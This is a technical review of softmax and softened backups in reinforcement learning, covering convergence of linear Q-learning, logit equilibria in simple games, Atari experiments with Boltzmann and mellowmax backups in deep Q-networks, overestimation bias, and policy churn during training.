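In Q-learning, the policy affects the data but not the target, because the update always uses the maximum action value. When the values are stored in a table, the estimates therefore approach the optimal values under almost any policy that keeps exploring, but with linear approximation the weights can grow without limit. Guin and Bhatnagar give an example in which every cost is zero, so the true values are zero, but the estimates diverge under uniformly random exploration.

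Melo and colleagues prove convergence for a fixed exploration policy under a condition they call restrictive. If all actions have features of the same size, the condition can hold only for γ below about 0.71.

A softmax policy can prevent divergence if its inverse temperature shrinks as the weights grow. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, study an agent that sometimes explores at random and otherwise uses softmax with

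β = κ/max(1, ‖w‖),

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector and κ is a constant. (They call this an adaptive temperature, though it multiplies the values and is therefore an inverse temperature.) Meyn had shown in 2024 that the weights eventually stay bounded under this policy. Liu and colleagues add a rate at which their expected squared length falls to a bounded level.

Once ‖w‖ exceeds 1, doubling all the weights halves β and leaves the policy unchanged. A given error in the weights therefore changes the policy less as the weights grow, in proportion to 1/‖w‖. The updates grow roughly in proportion to ‖w‖, which offsets this effect and keeps the average update Lipschitz in the weights. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves further convergence results for this policy and adds that the scaling keeps the agent from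 collapsing into pure exploitation.

Liu and colleagues' theorem requires a large κ and rare random exploration, whereas the SARSA theorems require an unresponsive policy. This is likely because a nearly greedy agent usually takes the action whose value Q-learning backs up, so its updates resemble those of SARSA, whose weights cannot diverge. The guarantee is also weaker, because the weights need not converge to a point and the bounded region need not lie near good values. Liu and colleagues also prove that Q-learning with a table and a fixed β of 1 converges to the optimal values.

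### Two softmax players

In a game, another player takes the place of the environment in the loop. Each player's payoffs depend on the other's current policy, and each responds with a softmax policy. Game theorists call a fixed point of this process a logit equilibrium. Each player's softmax policy maximizes expected payoff plus 1/β times the policy's entropy.

Suppose each player's payoffs lie within a range of width D. If one player's policy changes by τ in total variation, the other player's expected payoffs change by at most Dτ and their softmax policy changes by at most βDτ/2. When both players update simultaneously, the joint update is a contraction if β is below 2/D, or equivalently if the entropy weight 1/β exceeds D/2.

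This limit is exact in two simple games. In a coordination game, both players earn 1 if they choose the same of two actions and 0 otherwise, so D is 1. Below β = 2, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Above β = 2, there are two more equilibria, one favouring each action. In either of these, each player takes the favoured action with probability 0.98 at β = 4.

In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ, so D is 2 and the limit is β = 1. Choosing heads or tails with equal probability is the only equilibrium for every β, but when β is above 1, the players' probabilities keep circling around it. At β = 2, they settle into a four-round cycle in which each player's probability of heads switches between 0.98 and 0.02.

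Nair's constant of β/2 gives a similar condition in terms of the payoff matrix A. In a zero-sum game with policies p and q, one player's payoffs are Aq and the other's are −Aᵀp. Let ‖A‖ be the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. When one player's policy changes, the other's response changes by at most β‖A‖/2 or β‖Aᵀ‖/2 times as much, depending on which player is responding. In the Euclidean norm, ‖A‖ and ‖Aᵀ‖ are equal, so the entropy weight has to exceed ‖A‖/2. In other norms they can differ widely. For example, a matrix with ten 1s in one row and zeros elsewhere has a factor of 1 in the ℓ1 norm, but its transpose has a factor of 10. A change passes through both players in two rounds, so it is enough for the entropy weight to exceed √(‖A‖·‖Aᵀ‖)/2.

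Players can also damp their updates by moving only a fraction α of the way to the new policy. If the full update has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, the norm argument guarantees a factor of 1 − α(1 − L) per round, which is slower than L. In matching pennies, damping actually helps. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance by

√((1 − α)² + α²β²),

which is below 1 whenever α is less than 2/(1 + β²). At β = 2, any α below 0.4 makes nearby policies converge instead of circling. At β = 0.9, where full updates already converge, setting α to 0.55 improves the factor from 0.9 to 0.67.

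Damping can also help in the coordination game. At β = 4, suppose one player starts by choosing the first action with probability 0.9 and the other player starts by choosing it with probability 0.1. With full updates, they swap preferred actions every round and never reach an equilibrium. With α below 2/3, the oscillations die out and both players end up choosing at random. But damping doesn't remove the extra equilibria above β = 2, so the outcome still depends on the starting policies.

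## Experiments with softened backups in deep Q-networks

The convergence proofs for mellowmax assume a table of action values, and most proofs about learning loops assume linear estimates, so neither kind covers the neural networks that play video games. In 2019 and 2020, several groups replaced the maximum in these networks' training targets with the Boltzmann backup or mellowmax. Game scores usually rose, even with the Boltzmann backup, which can enlarge errors.

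### How a deep Q-network learns and overestimates

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action from a game's recent screen images. For each step in a batch of stored experience, the algorithm moves the network's estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. If the same weights supplied both the estimate and the target, every update would also shift the target. DQN therefore computes targets with a target network, an older copy of the weights that it refreshes at fixed intervals. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), DQN also clips every reward to −1, 0 or 1.

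The maximum makes these targets too high on average. Suppose two actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The higher estimate is then 0.56 too high on average. If this happened at every backup with γ = 0.99, the action values would end up about 56 too high. Double DQN, the algorithm in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), reduces this bias. It picks the next action with the current network but takes that action's value from the target network, which is less likely to overestimate it.

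### Six Atari games with a Boltzmann backup

Song and colleagues replaced the maximum in DQN's targets with the Boltzmann backup and changed nothing else. Their agents still acted greedily apart from occasional random moves, so the exploration rule cannot explain a difference in scores. They trained on six Atari games for 200 epochs, with five random seeds per setting. For each game, they tried β = 1, 5 and 10 and reported the best result. They tuned mellowmax's ω over the same three values. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

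| Game | Maximum | Boltzmann backup | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 8,332 (1,598) | 11,307 (1,333) | 11,776 (1,174) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,369 (219) | 2,857 (370) | 2,459 (130) |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 (11,059) | 106,422 (4,821) | 99,601 (19,272) |
| Breakout | 255 (65) | 346 (34) | 356 (26) |
| Asterix | 197 (135) | 8,868 (2,167) | 11,204 (3,818) |
| Seaquest | 4,090 (1,456) | 8,067 (1,647) | 6,476 (1,952) |

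The Boltzmann backup scored higher than the maximum backup in all six games, by at least 2.5 standard errors of the difference. Its average score was also higher than double DQN's in every game. The Boltzmann backup and mellowmax differed by more than two standard errors only in Ms. Pac-Man, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either.

Reporting the best of three settings favours the softened backups, for the same reason that the maximum overestimates action values. If all three settings were equally good, the best of their averages would be about 0.85 standard errors too high. In Ms. Pac-Man that is about 140 points, and the lead is 488, so tuning alone is unlikely to explain it.

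The Asterix result makes the Boltzmann backup's advantage look larger than it is, because the DQN agents in the comparison had stopped playing sensibly. They scored 197 in the table, whereas Pan and colleagues list 210 for random play and 4,359 for DQN. Song and colleagues report that overestimation eventually made DQN's gradient, which determines each weight update, explode in this game. Double DQN avoided the collapse and scored 5,524, so it is a fairer comparison for the Boltzmann backup's 8,868.

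### What happens when β is too small

Song and colleagues also put softmax weights into double DQN and published the scores for every β. In four of the six games, all three values of β scored higher than the maximum did; the exceptions were Asterix and Seaquest.

| Backup in double DQN | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 3,477 (460) | 272 (50) |
| β = 5 | 10,266 (2,682) | 2,701 (10) |
| β = 10 | 6,588 (1,183) | 6,254 (697) |
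| Maximum | 5,524 (695) | 5,695 (1,863) |

At β = 1 in Seaquest, agents scored less than a twentieth as much as those trained with the maximum. A likely cause is that the softened backup falls too far below the maximum. With 18 actions, about the most an Atari game offers, the shortfall can reach 1.46/β per backup. At β = 1 this exceeds the largest clipped reward, so the shortfall can cancel the benefit of reaching a good state. Song and colleagues' plots of estimated values suggest the same problem in Asterix, where β = 1 gave low estimates and low scores.

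The best β also depends on the rest of the algorithm. In Seaquest, β = 5 gave a score of 8,067 with ordinary DQN but only 2,701 with double DQN.

### Why the result does not contradict the theory

The convergence guarantee for backups that use the maximum does not apply to DQN either. A neural network only approximates its targets, and changing its weights to fit one state also changes its estimates for others, which can undo the contraction that the guarantee relies on. Asadi and Littman left the analysis of mellowmax with approximated values to future work.

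The counterexamples show that the Boltzmann backup can fail in particular decision processes, but they don't imply that it fails in most. Song and colleagues' agents act almost greedily, so values that are too low do no harm as long as the best action still has the highest estimate.

Song and colleagues did not test whether any game had several fixed points. Repeating a run with a different random seed is a weak test, because newly initialised networks usually start with values near zero and would tend to approach the same solution. In the earlier one-state example, every run that starts near zero at β = 1 ends at the low fixed point. A better test would start some networks with high values and others with low ones, then check whether they reach the same estimates.

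The Seaquest result at β = 5 would be worth checking for a low fixed point. Five runs averaged 2,701 with a standard deviation of only 10, which suggests that they all stalled at the same level. A low fixed point could cause this, but so could ordinary underestimation with a single fixed point.

### The overestimation argument

Song and colleagues attribute the higher scores to less overestimation. Their theorem assumes that all actions in a state have the same true value and that each estimate adds a random error. The Boltzmann backup never exceeds the maximum estimate, so it overestimates by no more than the maximum does. Its derivative with respect to β is the variance of the estimates under the softmax policy, which is never negative, so the overestimate grows with β.

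For the two tied actions with errors of standard deviation 1, the average overestimates are as follows, with β and ω set to 1.

| Backup | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 0.90 |
| Maximum | 0.56 |
| Boltzmann | 0.36 |
| Mellowmax | 0.21 |

Pan and colleagues prove part of this ordering. For any distribution of errors, the Boltzmann backup's bias is never above the maximum's, and log-sum-exp's is never below the maximum's. They also ran Q-learning with log-sum-exp on their 10 × 10 grid. At β = 100 it did much worse than ordinary Q-learning, which they attribute to extreme overestimation. It did better than ordinary Q-learning at values of β between 1,000 and 100,000, and almost the same at 1,000,000.

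Under the theorem's assumptions, the Boltzmann backup cannot underestimate on average. It is never below the plain mean of the estimated action values, and that mean is correct on average if the errors average zero. The underestimation at small β must therefore come from real differences between actions, which the theorem leaves out. A useful β must be low enough to dampen the errors but high enough to preserve those differences.

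The evidence from the games is less direct than the theorem. Song and colleagues show that the softened networks estimated lower values than DQN, but these estimates might be more accurate or might be too low. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation by comparing the estimates with the true value of the policy that acts greedily on them. Song and colleagues' plots do not include this comparison. Moreover, overestimation harms the policy only when it differs between actions.

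Their other explanation is that overestimated values can make training unstable by enlarging the difference between estimate and target. The gradient for one training step is this difference multiplied by the derivative of the estimate with respect to the weights, so a larger difference produces larger weight updates. Song and colleagues measured the gradient in the network's last layer, averaged over 50 inputs. The Boltzmann backup produced smaller and less variable gradients, and their variance generally grew with β. This fits the explanation, but smaller gradients could also be a by-product of smaller values.

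### Pan and colleagues' rising β

Pan and colleagues trained a DQN with βₜ = c·t², the kind of schedule that did best on their grid. Choosing c by hand for each game would take a lot of work, so their algorithm adjusts it during training. After each weight update, it calculates how a slightly different c would have changed the network's error on the next batch of experience, then moves c in the direction that reduces the error.

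The tests covered 49 Atari games, with 50 million training steps per run. The algorithm scored higher than DQN in 40 of them. On a human-normalised scale, where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, its median score over the games was 104.5%, compared with 84.7% for DQN. With c fixed and tuned by hand, the median was almost as high, at 104.0%, but the algorithm beat DQN in only 33 games.

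Some of the 40 wins are tiny, such as 30.9 against 30.8 in Freeway and 386.4 against 385.5 in Breakout. It is also unclear how many runs each score is based on, because the paper describes three runs per game in the text but a single seed in the caption of the full score table. According to the caption, the reference values come from a 2015 paper by Wang and colleagues. If these include the DQN scores, the comparison may also reflect differences between two implementations.

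The six games that Song and colleagues used are among the 49, so the gains can be set side by side.

| Game | DQN (Pan) | Rising β (Pan) | Change (Pan) | Change with fixed β (Song) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*Bert | 13,117 | 12,973 | −1% | +36% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,086 | 3,143 | +2% | +21% |
| Crazy Climber | 110,763 | 119,762 | +8% | +17% |
| Breakout | 385.5 | 386.4 | +0.2% | +35% |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 6,311 | +45% | 45 times as high |
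| Seaquest | 5,861 | 6,883 | +17% | +97% |

Pan and colleagues report higher DQN scores than Song and colleagues in all six games. In four of them, these DQN scores also exceed those that Song and colleagues obtained with the Boltzmann backup. Differences in testing may explain some of the gap, but it suggests that a weak baseline inflated the gains from a fixed β. A rising β should also have a smaller lasting effect, since the backup approaches the maximum as training continues.

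### Mellowmax without a target network

A target network makes learning more stable but slows it, because new information reaches the targets only at the next refresh. It also doubles the memory needed for weights. In *DeepMellow*, Kim, Asadi and colleagues (2019) removed the target network and replaced the maximum with mellowmax.

They argue that a target network helps partly by reducing random variation in the targets, and that mellowmax makes this less necessary. For small, uncorrelated errors that average zero, mellowmax exceeds its value for the true action values by about

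½ Σ ωπᵢ(1 − πᵢ)vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the variance of the error in action i's value and πᵢ is its softmax probability with β = ω. Kim and colleagues conclude that this bias always grows with ω. That is true when all actions tie. When one action is better, ωπᵢ(1 − πᵢ) rises and then falls as ω grows, just like the policy's sensitivity to errors. So a smaller ω does not always mean a smaller bias.

The experiments compared the mellowmax algorithm with DQN in two control tasks, Acrobot and Lunar Lander, and in the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. Each setting had 100 runs in Acrobot, 50 in Lunar Lander and 5 in each Atari game. When neither algorithm had a target network, the area under DQN's learning curve was 79% of the area for the best mellowmax setting in both control tasks, 65% in Breakout and 15% in Seaquest. Seaquest was chosen because DQN is known to do badly there without a target network.

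In three of the four tasks, mellowmax without a target network learned faster than DQN with a target network. There was no significant difference in Acrobot.

| Milestone | Mellowmax, no target network | DQN with target network |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, score of 0 | 517 episodes | 561 episodes |
| Breakout, score of 20 | 0.95 million steps | 5.03 million steps |
| Seaquest, score of 800 | 1.93 million steps | 4.06 million steps |
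| Breakout, score after 10 million steps | 38 | 26 |
| Seaquest, score after 8 million steps | 1,205 | 962 |

These Atari scores cover only early learning, since fully trained DQN agents score in the hundreds in Breakout and in the thousands in Seaquest. The results therefore do not show which algorithm would score higher after full training. Kim and colleagues also do not report results for mellowmax with a target network, which would show whether removing the network contributed to the faster learning.

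The best ω ranged from 1 in the control tasks to 30 in Seaquest and 1,000 in Breakout. In Seaquest, raising ω from 30 to 40 cut the area under the curve by more than two thirds. At ω = 1,000, mellowmax falls short of the maximum by at most 0.003 per backup, even with 18 actions. A correction this small seems unlikely to remove much overestimation, so the gain in Breakout may have another cause. It could be chance, since the comparison covered six settings with five runs each.

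### Later work on softened backups and overestimation

Gan and colleagues compared the backups in four smaller games, with five runs each. The Boltzmann backup and mellowmax had similar average scores, and both scored higher than DQN in all four games. In a simplified version of Asterix, for example, DQN scored 22.2, mellowmax 28.2 and the Boltzmann backup 29.8. Soft mellowmax, which Gan and colleagues developed, scored highest in every game, with 32.7 in Asterix.

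Researchers now also use these backups to design molecules and proteins. In *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, an agent builds an object piece by piece and receives a reward at the end from a model that predicts the object's usefulness. Log-sum-exp adds up the value of every object the agent could still build. Suppose the agent has finished a protein but could add five more amino acids, each of 20 kinds, to make any of 3.2 million longer proteins. At β = 1, log-sum-exp gives continuing a value of 15 even if the longer proteins all have a reward of 0, so the agent will usually continue unless the finished protein's reward exceeds 15. Mellowmax can instead undervalue continuing, because it can take up to 15 off the value of a single good protein among the 3.2 million.

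The paper's remedy, general mellowmax, raises soft mellowmax's weights wᵢ to a power q between 0 and 1:

(1/ω) log Σ wᵢ^q exp(ωxᵢ).

Setting q = 0 gives log-sum-exp, and q = 1 gives soft mellowmax. With α = ω = 1 and k actions, the paper bounds the distance from the maximum by 0.5 log k for soft mellowmax and 0.38 log k for general mellowmax with q ≈ 0.62. The paper reports candidates that are better than those from earlier methods and still diverse. The weights depend on the action values, so the general proof of non-expansion does not apply. The values still converge because construction never returns to an earlier state, and they can be computed from the finished objects in a limited number of steps.

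*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) also addresses overestimation by changing the backup, but it reverses Pan and colleagues' schedule, starting with the maximum and moving towards an average over the policy's actions. In its simulation with noisy action values, learning with the maximum was faster but the estimates settled above the optimal values, so the method moves away from the maximum later.

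*Deep Double Q-learning* reports that double DQN still overestimates action values. The method it proposes overestimates less and achieves better overall scores on 57 Atari games. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies how the bias depends on the number of actions. In a one-state problem where every action has an average reward of 0, Q-learning's highest estimate was too high and double Q-learning's was too low. Both errors grew as the number of actions rose from 20 to 80.

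Their method keeps two sets of action values. It shortlists the K actions with the highest values in one set, then takes the highest value that the other set gives to any action on the list. With K = 1 this is double Q-learning, and with all actions on the list it is the ordinary maximum, so K controls the bias much as β does. They list softmax and mellowmax targets among methods whose bias is always positive. That is wrong when actions differ in value, because without errors both backups are then below the maximum, which makes their bias negative.

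Double DQN remains the usual remedy for overestimated action values, and *Learning to Play* presents it that way. The Atari evidence for softened backups still rests largely on 2019 comparisons with DQN and double DQN. Those comparisons don't show whether a softened backup would improve newer methods, or whether its benefit comes from more accurate values or steadier training.

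## Measurements of policy sensitivity in trained networks

The bound of β/2 on a softmax policy's sensitivity is proved for all action values. Experiments can measure how close real networks come to the bound and how much their estimates change during training. Nair added artificial errors to network outputs and measured the response. Other researchers have counted how often a network's own training updates change its preferred action.

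### Nair's artificial errors

Nair ran an agent in two simulated control tasks, CartPole (two actions) and LunarLander (four actions). The agent's network outputs one number per action, and a softmax with inverse temperature β turns these numbers into probabilities. At 25,000 visited states, Nair added small random errors to the numbers and divided the size of the resulting change in the probabilities by the size of the errors. The ratio grew in proportion to β and stayed below β/2. In CartPole at β = 4, it reached 1.9996, just under the limit of 2.

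By the earlier formula for two actions, 2βp(1 − p), a ratio of 1.9996 requires each action's probability to be within about 0.007 of one half. Probabilities this close are common in an untrained network because its outputs tend to be similar for all actions. Nair describes the agent as "initialized randomly" and mentions no training, so the worst case occurs in states an agent visits, but it may be rare after training.

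Nair's formula takes the largest ratio over all states, but this experiment's result is described as an average. The figure of 1.9996 must be a maximum, because if the two errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they have the same sign half the time, and the ratio in those cases can't exceed about 1.09.

The agent uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts action probabilities directly to increase reward. Its outputs are preferences between actions, not estimates of future reward, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of errors in learned action values, even though the softmax formula is the same.

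Nair ran the same test on language models, which use softmax to weight other words when processing each word. On 100 prompts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the ratio reached 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B, against a limit of 0.5. These are the largest values over many softmax calculations, so a single near-tie is enough to produce them. In an image classifier with 100 or 1,000 classes, the ratios stayed well below 0.5. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a random error in so many numbers is rarely in the most harmful direction.

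### How often training changes the greedy action

When a deep Q-network learns from a batch of experience, its estimates also change in states outside the batch. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes the greedy action in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. They compared the current network with its target network when the target network was exactly one update old, using states from the agent's stored experience. The tests covered 15 Atari games with three runs each.

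Each update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent whose network has a memory. At roughly 10% per update, ten million updates would change the greedy action a million times in the average state. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

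In R2D2, policies 100 updates apart generally differed in 20% to 60% of states, not much more than policies 20 updates apart, so the changes don't accumulate steadily. The greedy action probably switches back and forth in some states and stays the same in others.

Schaul and colleagues tested several possible causes:

- **Equivalent actions.** Some Atari actions have the same effect, so switching between them would be harmless. But when the researchers gave the agent three copies of every action, the switches were not mainly between copies.
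- **Changing data.** The agent's behaviour affects the data it learns from. After 50 million frames, the researchers froze the policy that collected the data, and the learning network kept changing its greedy actions at a similar rate.
- **Changing targets.** Churn also continued when the network learned from the returns the frozen policy actually received instead of from its own estimates.
- **Network depth.** Churn fell sharply when only the last layer could learn, which makes the estimates linear in fixed features.

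They conclude that churn needs both noisy updates and a nonlinear network, in which each update can affect every state. The chattering seen in linear SARSA is an unlikely explanation. It arises when a model can't represent the values accurately, but networks with more capacity generally churned more.

Small action gaps also contribute to churn. Advantage learning, which widens the gaps by lowering the values of inferior actions, reduced churn substantially. In Catch, a small game where the exact optimal values are known, most late changes occurred in states where the best actions tie. Such changes do not lower the score if the agent plays well afterwards, which helps explain how an agent can keep a steady score in Pong while about 5% of its greedy actions change per update.

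### Whether churn helps or harms learning

Frequent changes in the greedy action also make an agent explore. In many games, double DQN learned well without deliberate random moves after a short initial phase. When Schaul and colleagues also made the agent act with its target network, which stays fixed for 7,500 updates, performance often collapsed. Refreshing the acting network about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, so exploration requires far fewer policy changes than double DQN produces.

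Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, emphasise the harm from unintended changes in action values. These changes alter the greedy actions, which alters later training targets and so causes further changes in the values. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, they compared versions of a double DQN network up to 20 updates apart and found that the share of states with a different greedy action rose to over 20%.

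Their remedy, CHAIN, penalises changes in the network's outputs on a second batch of experience. It reduced churn and raised scores in MinAtar, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest. These gains are compatible with the exploration results because CHAIN reduces churn without eliminating it.

Lowering the learning rate is a simpler way to reduce churn. Tang and Berseth conclude that this doesn't solve the problem, but their results are mixed. Halving double DQN's learning rate raised its average score from 15.1 to 19.3 in Asterix and from 49.2 to 55.8 in Freeway. For TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, halving the rate lowered the score in both tasks they tested.

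Churn also weakens methods that limit policy changes directly. PPO discourages an update from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 10%, but it checks only the states in the current batch. Tang and Berseth point out that the same update can exceed the limit in other states. With CHAIN, PPO scored higher in most of their control tasks.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a lasting effect of value churn in one small gridworld. PPO's value network generalised wrongly, and the agent learned to avoid a room on the optimal route. Its returns then recovered, but only because it no longer entered the room. A variant that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it found the optimal route.

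### From value changes to softmax changes

These churn rates are for greedy policies. How much a softmax policy would have changed depends on the action gaps and on how much the values change per update. Schaul and colleagues plot gaps for Atari, and Tang and Berseth plot value changes for MinAtar, but neither paper gives both for the same agent, so the inputs below are illustrative.

Suppose there are two actions in each state, and the gaps between their values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Each update raises one value by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, with either direction equally likely. The gap then grows or shrinks by 0.2. The greedy action changes if the gap shrinks and was below 0.2, which happens in

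½(1 − exp(−0.2)) ≈ 9%

of states. Value changes of only a tenth of the average gap are thus enough to reproduce the churn rate of double DQN.

For a softmax policy, the total variation distance in each state is the difference between two logistic curves. The second column of the table shows this distance averaged over the gaps.

| Policy | Average change | Largest possible change in a state | States that change by more than 0.1 |
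|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | none |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.039 | 0.05 | none |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 0.085 | 0.46 | 26% |
| Softmax, β = 100 | 0.091 | 0.9999 | 11% |
| Greedy | 0.091 | 1 | 9% |

At β = 10, the softmax policy changes almost as much on average as the greedy policy. Its changes are moderate rather than complete reversals, but they occur in many more states. If gaps between action values of every size were equally common, the average change would be the same for every β. Lowering β reduces the average only once 1/β is comparable to the typical gap, and by then the agent often takes the worse action.

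The closest published measurement is a preliminary test by Schaul and colleagues with IMPALA, an agent that stores its action probabilities in a separate part of the network. They measured total variation directly and found policy changes comparable to those of their other Atari agents. The changes decreased to zero with the learning rate.

### Growing values and a fixed β

Action values often start near zero and spread apart as the agent learns. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it fails, with γ = 0.99. An untrained network may assign every action a value near 0. After training, a safe action can be worth nearly 100 and a fatal one only 1. With β fixed at 1, the agent's choices go from almost uniform to almost deterministic.

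Whether the policy also becomes more sensitive depends on whether the errors grow with the gaps. If the gaps and the value changes in the example above both grow tenfold, a policy with β = 1 behaves like the one with β = 10 in the table, so the average change rises from 0.039 to 0.085 and the largest possible change from 0.05 to 0.46. If only the gaps grow, the average change falls to about 0.009, because fewer states are close to a tie.

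In PPO, the network can sharpen the policy without any change in β, because doubling all its outputs has the same effect as doubling β. A fixed β limits how much a given error in the outputs changes the policy, but it doesn't limit how far the outputs move when the weights change.

One common remedy is to adjust the temperature 1/β during training to keep the policy's entropy near a target. This counteracts growth in the values but does not depend on their accuracy. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) instead tie the temperature to the disagreement between value estimates, aiming for separate training runs of the same algorithm to produce similar policies.

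They prove that if two runs use the same temperature in a state, and it is at least ε/κ, the KL divergence between their policies there is at most 2κ. Here ε is the largest difference between the runs' action values in that state, and κ is a chosen constant. Under the same condition, the earlier bound, β²ε²/2, is at most κ²/2, which is much smaller when κ is small. At κ = 0.1, the two limits are 0.2 and 0.005.

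A single run has no access to the values from other runs, so the algorithm trains two value networks on the same data and raises the temperature where their estimates differ. If the estimates and the difference between them both grow tenfold, so does the temperature, within preset limits, and the policy stays the same. In 18 continuous-control tasks, Hussing and colleagues report that this reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of returns by around half, but learning was somewhat slower. Because the two networks learn from the same data, they can produce similar wrong estimates, and the temperature then stays low despite the error.
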